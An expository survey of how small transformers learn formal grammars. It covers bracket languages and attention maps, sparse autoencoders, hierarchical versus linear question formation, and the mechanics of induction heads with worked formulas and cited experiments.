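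### Solving brackets without a visible stack

Bracket languages are a simpler case, where mathematicians can say exactly which attention patterns work. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a network whose attention followed the last unmatched bracket, as a stack would. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether such patterns are typical. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component of a network at a time.

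They began with a proof about two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no bearing on which closing bracket may come later. If $u$ stands for a bracket's contribution to the second layer's attention output, before any rescaling, a perfect predictor must satisfy

$$u(\text{opening bracket})+u(\text{matching closing bracket})=0.$$

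For example, after "[ { }", the contributions of the two braces cancel and that of "[" remains, so the feed-forward block can identify "]" as the closing bracket allowed next.

The proof that this is necessary inserts the same matched pair into a string many times. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up while the contribution of the last unmatched bracket stayed the same size. Because the network rescales the total to a fixed length, that contribution would eventually become negligible. For networks that are only nearly perfect on strings of length *N*, a similar argument shows that each remainder can be at most proportional to 1/*N*.

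Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, in which every earlier position gets the same weight. A network with uniform attention needs a start symbol, because without one a string and the same string written twice would have the same average. With one, it can handle strings of any length as long as nesting depth is limited, and its attention map shows no sign of a stack.

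Training could still favour stack-like solutions, so Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All of the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. They then compared the attention maps of 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, measuring the sum of squared differences between two maps on the same 16-bracket string. The average was 2.20 for networks with positional encoding and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for maps made of random numbers. Most of the attention patterns did not resemble a stack.

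The attention patterns varied much less when the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied exactly the type and depth of each bracket; the average difference fell to 0.24. Attention patterns may therefore be more consistent where the rest of the architecture leaves fewer ways to solve the task.

Like attention maps, individual weight matrices don't reliably show what a transformer computes. Wen and colleagues proved that, for any one weight matrix in a large enough random transformer, there are two ways to prune the transformer that leave that matrix the same in both versions but produce different functions. It was more useful to measure how completely matched brackets cancelled in the whole computation. Networks with more complete cancellation did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training with a penalty for any change in output when matched pairs were placed in front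 of a string improved both the cancellation and the accuracy.

These results undermine the inference from an attention pattern to the algorithm a model uses. Models with uniform attention can solve bracket languages and learn most of cfg3f, so good performance is no reason to expect a readable pattern. The results do not contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, which average over many strings rather than relying on a single attention map. Wen and colleagues also note that their argument does not rule out studies that work out how all the parts of one network fit together.

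### Sparse autoencoders on languages with known features

A probe can only find properties that the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to discover them. It learns to rebuild a model's vector $x$ from a few active units, which researchers call latents:

$$\text{SAE}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Researchers keep most latents inactive either by adding a penalty on their total activity or by keeping only the *k* largest (the top-*k* method). They hope that each latent will stand for one meaningful feature. On a formal language they can check this, because the grammar supplies a list of features.

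In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-2, on arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and on simple English sentences with a subject, verb and object. Over 99% of the strings each transformer generated were valid. The researchers then trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer.

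The top-*k* autoencoders found sensible features. On Dyck-2, some latents were active only above a certain nesting depth. For arithmetic, one latent was active exactly when one more expression would complete the string. For English, each part of speech had corresponding latents.

However, clamping these latents had almost no effect. Menon and colleagues gave the arithmetic model four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and held the counting latent at its largest value, at zero, or at the negative of its largest value. The model generated the correct number of expressions every time. Clamping the adjective latent left the mix of parts of speech in the English output essentially unchanged. The models may still use this information, because other latents can carry it when one is clamped. But even when a latent's activity closely matched a concept, that match didn't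 show how the latent would affect the model's output.

The autoencoders were also sensitive to how they were trained. One check replaces the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measures the percentage of generated strings that are valid. With the top-*k* method and no normalisation, the averages were 49% for Dyck-2, 99.9% for arithmetic and 92% for English. When the researchers normalised both inputs and reconstructions, all three fell below 1%. These are averages over several sizes and sparsity settings, so the best single autoencoder in each group may have done much better.

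To get latents that affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the autoencoder's training loss. It takes the latents $l_1$ and $l_2$ of two similar tokens in a string, blends them, and penalises the difference between the model's output on the blend and the same blend of its separate outputs:

$$\left\|\,g(\lambda l_1+(1-\lambda)l_2)-\big(\lambda g(l_1)+(1-\lambda)g(l_2)\big)\right\|^2.$$

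Here $g$ is the rest of the model's computation and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, clamping had the expected effects. For instance, raising the adjective latent produced more nouns, since only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. Larger shifts also made many sentences ungrammatical.

The method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this grammar, each of these has a fixed set of words that may follow it. What may follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, which the model has to use attention to determine. The extra term rewards latents with a nearly linear effect on the output, and attention is far from linear. This probably also explains why the method found nothing in the Dyck-2 and arithmetic models, which depend more on attention.

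Later work on models trained on text suggests that the choice of autoencoder matters for such tests. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that respond to one word and its variants. In the same language model, ablating such a latent destroyed the prediction of the word under one family of autoencoders, but under another the model compensated almost immediately. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) checks autoencoders against known combinations of word and grammatical position, such as "see" as the verb. As one would expect, ordinary top-*k* autoencoders matched these combinations less well than autoencoders trained with the combinations as labels.

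Some latents do appear to have grammatical effects. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a latent that marks plural nouns for living things and partly causes later verbs to be plural. Menon and colleagues' negative result is therefore best taken as a warning to test each latent's effect separately.

### How much depth parsing requires

Mathematical results about what a transformer can compute narrow down which algorithms a trained model might plausibly use. For a grammar of fixed depth, the construction with position-only attention needs a number of layers proportional to that depth. It also gives each nonterminal its own direction in the residual stream, an arrangement that a linear probe can read.

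The proof does not cover cfg3, however. It assumes that all the rules for a given nonterminal have the same length, whereas in cfg3 the symbol 8 can become 331 or 12. The construction also grows with the number of possible tree shapes, which is about 10⁸⁸ for a seven-level tree whose nodes may each have two or three children. The theorem shows that layers can represent levels of a grammar, but it can't explain how a network with 86 million parameters learned cfg3f.

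Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot, in general, recognize whether a string fits a grammar with unlimited nesting. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers can do this if they repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs and have blank padding tokens after the input to use as working space.

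Filling in the table from short stretches to long ones can take as many rounds as the tree has levels, and a lopsided tree has about as many levels as the string has symbols. Jerad and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by cutting the tree near its middle. Their table has extra entries for a constituent with a gap in it, such as "the root generates 331 followed by an 8", where the contents of the second 8 are worked out separately. Each cut leaves much smaller pieces, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the string's length *N*.

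The construction requires order *N*⁶ padding tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for a string of 250 symbols, ignoring constant factors. The exponent is six because an entry with a gap has four positions, two for the constituent and two for the gap, and the next cut can involve two more. When every complete string has only one parse, order *N*³ padding tokens are enough, about 16 million for the same string, but the number of repetitions rises from order log *N* to order (log *N*)². If each rule also has at most one nonterminal on its right-hand side, the padding falls to order *N*² and the repetitions return to order log *N*.

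These figures are upper bounds from particular constructions for an idealised form of attention, so a more efficient method may exist. In Jerad and colleagues' experiments, transformers with repeated layers and padding often did better than those of fixed depth. The largest gains in accuracy, 4 to 8 percentage points, came on harder languages such as Dyck-2 and palindromes.

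## The order in which grammatical structure is learned, and how it generalises

The probes in the previous section read parse trees from fully trained networks. Researchers can also save copies of a network during training to see which parts of a grammar it learns first. They can then test which rule it has learned when the training strings fit more than one.

### Splitting the loss over parts of a grammar

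In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) divide a grammar into subgrammars. An inner subgrammar consists of one nonterminal and all the rules that can take part in expanding it, such as the rules for noun phrases in a grammar of English. One of their test grammars generates strings with three sections: a pattern such as aacbb, an arithmetic expression and a run of x's. Each section has its own subgrammar, and special tokens mark its start and end.

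The excess loss on the whole grammar is the sum of the excess losses on its subgrammars. To see why, suppose every string has a section $a$ from subgrammar $A$ followed by a section $b$ from subgrammar $B$. The true probability of the string is $P_A(a)\,P_B(b)$. A model that predicts one token at a time gives it probability $Q(a)\,Q(b\mid a)$. The logarithm turns these products into sums:

$$\log\frac{P(ab)}{Q(ab)}=\log\frac{P_A(a)}{Q(a)}+\log\frac{P_B(b)}{Q(b\mid a)}.$$

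Averaging over all strings gives the KL divergence, with one term per section. Each section can be split again in the same way, down to subgrammars that contain no smaller ones.

Recursion multiplies the loss. If $R$ is the number of copies of the root symbol in the rule that expands it, the total loss is $C/(1-\mathbb{E}[R])$, where $C$ is the loss from the non-recursive parts. This assumes that the model treats a subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs. For example, let S become "x" with probability $p$ and "(S and S)" otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}[R]=2(1-p)$ and the loss is $C/(2p-1)$, which is 1.25$C$ for $p=0.9$ but 5$C$ for $p=0.6$. Strings with more recursion contain more copies of S, so the same small error occurs more often.

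Schulz and colleagues trained very small transformers, with one to four layers, on several such grammars. The losses on all the subgrammars fell together, whereas the researchers say children master simple parts of a grammar before starting on harder ones.

The sum alone doesn't explain this, because a network could in principle reduce one term to zero before the next began to fall. Schulz and colleagues prove that learning is parallel if a training step that helps one subgrammar never hurts another. They believe their networks meet this condition but have not tested it. The condition allows one subgrammar to improve much faster than the rest, so "parallel" here means only that the subgrammars are not learned strictly one after another.

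Training on one subgrammar first, with the total amount of training held constant, lowered the final loss of some two-layer networks but not of four-layer ones. It also made networks with different random starting weights more alike by the end of training, even where it did not lower the loss. On a grammar resembling Python code, the average similarity between the attention outputs of two such networks (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.25 to 0.30 with two layers and from 0.25 to 0.32 with four.

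A network could reach low loss without learning the recursive rule. Schulz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on nested brackets and tested it on increasingly long inputs that all had the same correct next-token probabilities. The error stayed low when they added more brackets side by side, but grew when they nested the brackets more deeply. Only about 1% of bracket groups in this grammar are more than 20 levels deep, so such errors have little effect on the average loss.

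### Why deeper structure needs more data

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* that networks learn a grammar in distinct stages. They used the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars simple enough for exact calculation. Every symbol expands into $s$ symbols of the next level, so after $L$ levels every string has $s^L$ tokens and the same tree shape. Each level has $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, drawn at random when the grammar is created. No two symbols share an expansion, so if $s=2$, a pair of sibling tokens always identifies its parent, unlike in cfg3.

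The network has to predict the last token from all the others without seeing the hidden symbols. Pairs of tokens with the same parent have the same statistical relationship to the last token, so the network can discover the hidden symbols by grouping pairs that predict that token in the same way.

This only works if the correlations stand out from the noise in a finite sample. Each link on the path through the tree between two tokens adds a random choice among $m$ expansions, so the squared correlation shrinks by a factor of $m$ per link. The squared noise shrinks in proportion to the number of training strings $P$. Setting the two equal gives the number of strings needed to discover $\ell$ levels of hidden structure:

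$$P_\ell\approx\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f},\qquad f=\frac{m}{v^{s-1}}.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of all possible expansions that the grammar uses. One more level adds two links to the path, one up and one down, so it requires $m^2$ times as much data.

A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, should need less. Once it can recognise a hidden symbol near the end of the string, it can recognise that symbol everywhere. It can then correlate the last token with hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree than the tokens below them. Each further level then multiplies the requirement by only $m$, giving $v\,m^{\ell+2}/(1-f)$. The table applies both formulas to one of the grammars in the experiments, with $s=2$, $v=16$ and $m=4$. The theory leaves out constant factors, so the ratios are more meaningful than the absolute numbers.

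| Hidden levels discovered | Strings needed, transformer | Strings needed, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

The remaining excess loss after $\ell$ levels is proportional to $f^\ell$. Combining this with the data requirements gives a scaling law for each design, where $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data:

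$$\mathcal{L}(P)-\mathcal{L}_\infty\propto P^{\frac{\log f}{2\log m}}\ \text{(transformer)},\qquad \mathcal{L}(P)-\mathcal{L}_\infty\propto P^{\frac{\log f}{\log m}}\ \text{(convolutional)}.$$

For the grammar in the table, the exponents are −1/2 and −1. Cutting the excess loss to a tenth would take 100 times as much data for a transformer and 10 times as much for a convolutional network.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with four-layer networks on strings of 16 tokens. The transformer's loss fell in steps, and the plateaus matched the losses of ideal predictors that use only the last 1, 3, 7 or 15 tokens before the target. Both scaling laws fitted the measured losses for several values of $v$ and $m$. The researchers also trained a network with the same local connections as the convolutional one but separate weights at each position. It learned as fast as the convolutional network for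 the first two steps in the loss, then slowed to the transformer's rate, which suggests that the convolutional network's later advantage comes from sharing weights.

The comparison favours the convolutional network, which had one layer for each level of the tree and filters that lined up exactly with the sibling pairs. Filters would not line up this way on text. The transformers were also simplified, with no feed-forward blocks.

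Schulz and colleagues note that the parallel learning they observed contrasts with the stages Cagnetta and Wyart found in earlier work on such grammars, and they leave reconciling the two to future research. The results probably differ partly because the two groups measured different things. The stages describe how much of the context a network uses for a single prediction at the end of the string, while the parallel curves track separate parts of a grammar, each with its own predictions throughout the string. Schulz and colleagues' strings also contain tokens that mark most of the subgrammars, whereas a network trained on the random hierarchy model has to infer every hidden symbol from weak correlations.

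### Broad categories before narrow ones

Cagnetta and colleagues connect the staged learning to the wider idea that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) report in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* that transformers start from the most abstract patterns, which seems to conflict with that idea.

Their grammar has four main categories of 40 tokens each, M, N, P and Q, which always occur in that order. P and Q are each divided into halves and then quarters, and each quarter of P can be followed only by the matching quarter of Q. In one training run, the token embeddings formed separate clusters for P and Q by step 24,000, for the halves by step 69,000 and for the quarters by step 134,000. On average, the predictions of 100 networks with different random starting weights reflected these distinctions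 in the same order, as did those of networks trained with the categories in five other sequences.

Early in training, the networks overgeneralised. At step 15,000, one network ranked all 40 Q tokens above every other token, but it mixed up the four quarters. It gave some combinations that never occurred in training a higher probability than some that did.

This is consistent with the simple-first account, because in this grammar the most abstract pattern is also the simplest. Every training string is evidence that Q follows P, but only a quarter of them show which tokens follow a particular quarter of P. Learning the broad category also reduces the loss most. Guessing evenly among all 170 tokens gives a loss of 5.14 nats, and knowing that a Q comes next lowers it to 3.69. Narrowing Q to the right half and then the right quarter lowers the loss by only 0.69 nats each time. "Abstract" here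 means that a category is broad, while "deep" in the random hierarchy model means that a hidden symbol is far up the tree.

The finding conflicts with bottom-up accounts of language learning, in which a learner starts with patterns tied to particular words and gradually generalises. But it comes from very small networks, with one layer, one head and four numbers to represent each token. A larger network might separate the categories at more similar times. The grammar also has no recursion, so the experiment can't show when a network would learn nested structure.

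### Two rules that fit the same sentences

To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the speaker moves the one that belongs to the main verb, which is the hierarchical rule. A simpler, linear rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules give the correct question for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

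Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on 50,000 questions that fit both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. In another 50,000 examples, the networks had to copy a sentence. Some of these sentences had a clause attached to the subject, as in "the walrus that doesn't sing", but the networks never saw the corresponding questions in training. On those questions, a network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

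The result depended on what the networks were trained to predict. Of the five training methods tested, only ordinary language modelling, which trains a network to predict every token including those of the input sentence, gave good generalisation on all five grammatical tasks. Its accuracy on the unseen English questions averaged about 75% over five training runs with different random seeds. When the loss covered only the output, a 12-layer network averaged 60% at best. Earlier studies had concluded that transformers generalise linearly, and Ahuja and colleagues attribute that conclusion to training that left the input out of the loss.

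The networks usually learned to handle familiar sentences well before they generalised hierarchically. To see what happened in between, Ahuja and colleagues searched for subsets of attention heads that each follow a single rule. They froze the weights and trained a switch for each head, using some of the unseen questions to guide the search. In a network that scored 30% on those questions, they found a subset that followed the hierarchical rule and scored 100%, and another that followed the linear rule and scored 0%. Both handled familiar sentences almost perfectly. The same search failed on untrained networks, so it did not create the rules itself. They could find both subsets for most of training. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subset.

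### Is the hierarchical rule simpler?

The linear rule is easier to state, so it may seem odd that networks would end up with the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues argue that a language model has to predict whole sentences, and that a hierarchical grammar can be the simpler description of these. They measured this with Bayes' rule:

$$p(G\mid D)\propto p(D\mid G)\,p(G).$$

The likelihood $p(D\mid G)$ is higher when grammar $G$ fits the data $D$ closely, and the prior $p(G)$ is higher when the grammar has fewer symbols and rules. The researchers used both to compare four grammars on a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject. The context-free grammar makes each verb agree with its true subject. The regular grammar builds sentences from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. The flat grammar lists memorised sentence types, and the one-state grammar lets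 any word class follow any other. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Log prior, 120 sentence types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar is best overall, because it needs only 38 rules. The regular grammar fits slightly better but needs 63. Networks trained on these sentences chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly 100% of the time. With 12 types, the one-state grammar is best overall, and the networks chose the hierarchically correct verb about 50% of the time, showing no preference for or against it. The same grammars came out best when the researchers varied how strongly the prior penalises complexity.

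Two datasets are weak evidence for a general explanation, and the smaller one fits it only loosely. Even with 12 types, the context-free grammar beats the regular one, so comparing only those two would wrongly predict hierarchical generalisation. The explanation fits this dataset only because the one-state grammar beats both. That grammar allows word classes in any order, and a score of 50% is not evidence that the networks learned anything like it.

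### How the data mix and the random seed decide the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the choice of rule to particular sentences in the training data. They kept the question examples fixed, changed the sentences to be copied, and trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each version. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the copied sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, but networks strongly favoured that rule when every copied sentence had one. This structure, called centre embedding, puts a varying number of words between a subject and its verb, so neighbouring words are a poor guide to which verb form should come next. This may be why it matters whether a network also has to predict the input sentence.

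Mixed data made the outcome unpredictable. All the networks did equally well on familiar sentences, but in some runs the accuracy on unseen questions fluctuated throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between copies of the network saved every 2,000 steps. The runs that stabilised ended near either 100% or 0%. When 10% of the copied sentences favoured the linear rule, networks trained on the same data learned different rules depending on the random seed. An average such as Ahuja and colleagues' 75% can therefore combine results from networks that behave completely differently.

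The number of distinct syntax trees among the centre-embedded sentences also mattered. With fewer than about five, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general rule.

This suggests another explanation for why the networks showed no preference on Ahuja and colleagues' smaller dataset. Its 12 sentence types fall within the unstable range, so the networks may have had too few structures to generalise from, whichever grammar was simplest. The tasks differ, however, so the thresholds may not carry over.

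### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

A network's internals might show which rule it has learned when its answers on familiar sentences can't. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings with one type of bracket. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could learn to check the nesting or simply count. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each in an invalid order.

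All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the test strings, most followed either the nesting rule or the counting rule. A small third group judged test strings by the first bracket alone, although those networks did not rely on this shortcut for familiar strings. One-layer networks never learned to check nesting, and two-layer networks did so more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but the others towards counting, so neither rule was simpler for every network.

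Li and colleagues then looked at attention on familiar strings only. A string can't be properly nested if, at any point, it has had more closing brackets than opening ones. Some heads gave clearly more or clearly less attention to the positions where this happened than to the rest. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to check nesting on the test strings. Among 79 other networks, trained to form questions, those with a head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were much more likely to follow the hierarchical rule.

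These heads did not always help to carry out the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues replaced all attention in the bracket networks with uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues had shown can be enough for brackets. This lowered accuracy on the test strings in networks with heads that consistently attended to the violations, but raised it in networks with heads that switched between violations and valid positions depending on how the string ended. In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads had essentially no effect on which rule the networks followed.

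An attention pattern can therefore predict a network's behaviour without causing it. Ablation on familiar data can also be misleading. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the test strings. Li and colleagues' approach depended on knowing the candidate rules in advance and having hundreds of networks in which to check the correlation. They acknowledge that both conditions may be missing for models trained on real-world data.

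## How an induction head works

Researchers can describe induction heads in much more detail than the heads in the grammar experiments, where they could often see where a head attended but not exactly what it computed. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Together they form a model circuit, a set of network parts that jointly carry out one computation.

### Copying B after A

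Suppose the input is A B C A and the model has to predict the next token. B followed A last time, so B is a sensible guess.

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that earlier token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at B's position now encodes that the current token is B and the previous token is A. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the head can keep the two identities separate by rotating the copied information into directions that the current token's identity does not occupy. The residual stream has enough room for this when it has many more dimensions than there are different tokens.

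In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final A represents "A", while the key at each position represents the previous token. In the table, a key that matches the query gets a score of 4, and any other key gets 0.

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

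The key at position 2 matches the query, but the value there represents B itself. The head therefore adds mostly "B" to the residual stream at the last position. This raises B's logit, the score that the final softmax turns into a probability. These steps work for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tested this description on two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one position back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on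 two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The simple description is almost complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

Some models reach the same result differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends there.

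### Why one layer is usually not enough

A head computes each attention score from the vectors at two positions. In a one-layer model, the vector at B's position encodes only B and its position, so the score can't depend on whether A came just before B.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In the proof, Alice has a list of $k$ bits and Bob needs one of them, but only Bob knows which. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's symbols. Bob writes "?" before the bit he needs, 0 before every other bit, and another "?" at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob needs the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A model that predicts the token after the previous "?" gives Bob his answer.

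With one layer, the attention output at the end is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can add up the contributions of her positions without knowing where Bob wrote "?", and send him the result. The size of her message is proportional to $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits per number. Bob could need any of the $k$ bits, so a message that always works must contain at least $k$ bits, and $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant vector length are enough, and $p$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

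The theorem describes how size must grow, and it does not rule out every practical one-layer model. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is about 147,000, which is large enough to satisfy the bound for contexts of a few thousand tokens. Elhage and colleagues, and later Olsson and colleagues, provided the evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't form induction heads by training such models.

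One layer can be enough if a single position already holds the information about neighbouring tokens. A common test is associative recall, where the input lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key. In J 4 M 7 Q 2 M, for example, the answer is 7. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) proved that a small one-layer transformer can do this when each key and its value share a position. The construction represents each token as a point on a circle, so the dot product of two points is largest when they are the same. With 100 tokens, though, neighbouring points have a dot product of 0.998, compared with 1 for a match, so the construction needs very sharp attention. Small one-layer models learned the task from random weights when their vectors were longer.

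Hampe and colleagues showed that when keys and values occupy consecutive positions, as in ordinary text, the required size of a one-layer model grows slightly faster than the vocabulary. One-layer models also struggled to learn this version of the task, even with small vocabularies. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head solves the problem by copying the key to its value's position.

Olsson and colleagues removed the obstacle by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position $j$ is a mixture of the ordinary keys at $j$ and $j-1$:

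$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If it is near 0, the key at B's position describes A, and a single layer can match it. One-layer models with this change showed the improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked.

### Testing for induction heads

Analysing weights directly is much harder in large models with feed-forward blocks, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

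For a block of $L$ random tokens written twice, the prefix-matching score of a head is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}A_{i,\,i-L+1},$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The earlier copy of token $i$ is at position $i-L$, so the token after it is at $i-L+1$. A perfect induction head scores 1. With $L=50$, a head that attends equally to all positions up to the current one scores about 0.014.

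Random tokens matter because ordinary text is partly predictable without copying. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word because it often occurs in similar sentences. When a block of random tokens repeats, a model can predict the next token only from the earlier copy.

The copying requirement in Olsson and colleagues' definition also excludes some heads that match prefixes. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that had high prefix-matching scores but lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

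### Counting when the matches disagree

In the examples so far, each token had only one possible successor, but in the sequence a b a a b a, the token a has two. Before the final a, it occurs three times, followed twice by b and once by another a, so the observed frequencies are 2/3 for b and 1/3 for a.

The same two heads can compute these frequencies. The token before positions 2, 4 and 5 is a, so those three positions match the query. If they get equal scores and the other positions get very low ones, the softmax gives each match a weight of 1/3. The tokens there are b, a and b. Writing a as (1, 0) and b as (0, 1), the head's output is

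$$\tfrac13(0,1)+\tfrac13(1,0)+\tfrac13(0,1)=\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right).$$

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences where this kind of counting is useful. They generated each sequence from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Since they drew the probabilities afresh each time, the model could not store them in its weights. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely in advance, the best estimate that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

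$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the total number of times any token has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of different tokens. For a b a a b a, this gives (2+1)/(3+2) = 3/5 for b and 2/5 for a. The estimate is less extreme than the raw frequencies because three observations are weak evidence.

An attention head can make this correction too. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a token whose value is the uniform distribution, here (1/2, 1/2). If this token's score is log 2 higher than a match's, it gets twice the weight. The three matches then have weights of 1/5 each and the extra token has 2/5, so the probability of b is 1/5 + 1/5 + (2/5 × 1/2) = 3/5.

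This construction reads the head's output directly as probabilities. A standard transformer applies another softmax at the end, so it has to produce log probabilities. Edelman and colleagues' trained models still came close to the best possible predictor. In the first layer, each token attended to the one before it, and in the second, the last token attended to tokens that had followed its own earlier occurrences.

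### Partial matches as smoothing

When the next token depends on several previous ones, exact matches become rare. With a vocabulary of five tokens and a context of two, there are 25 possible contexts, and a short sequence may contain some of them only once or not at all. Pure counting gives zero probability to any continuation that has not appeared in the sequence. Older language models counted n-grams (runs of *n* tokens) and had the same problem, so their designers developed smoothing methods to handle it.

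D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that induction heads can smooth in a similar way. In their two-layer model, $k$ heads in the first layer copy the $k$ previous tokens to each position. A head in the second layer then compares the current context with every earlier one. In the simplest case, where each matching token adds the same amount $\beta$ to the score, the probability of token $m$ is

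$$P(m)=\frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m}e^{\beta o_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta o_s}}.$$

The sums run over earlier positions $s$ that have a full context before them, $x_s$ is the token at that position, and $o_s$ is the number of context tokens that match.

In the earlier sequence `a b a a b a`, now with $k=2$, the current context is `b a`, which occurred once before, followed by `a`. Pure counting therefore gives `a` a probability of 1 from a single observation. The context `a a` matches only in its most recent token, and `b` followed it. Two other contexts don't match, and `a` followed both. With $\beta=1$, the full match has weight $e^2=7.39$, the partial match has weight $e=2.72$, and the other two have weight 1 each. This gives `a` a probability of about 0.78 and `b` about 0.22. As $\beta$ grows, the estimate approaches pure counting. At $\beta=0$, it ignores the context and uses only how often each token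 occurred.

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a standard n-gram method, also mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts, but in fixed proportions. In the transformer, the proportions depend on which matches the sequence contains. If the full context has never occurred, the estimate comes from the shorter matches. Unlike Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the transformer also counts contexts that match only in an older token. A start token can provide the same uniform correction as Kazemian and colleagues' extra token.

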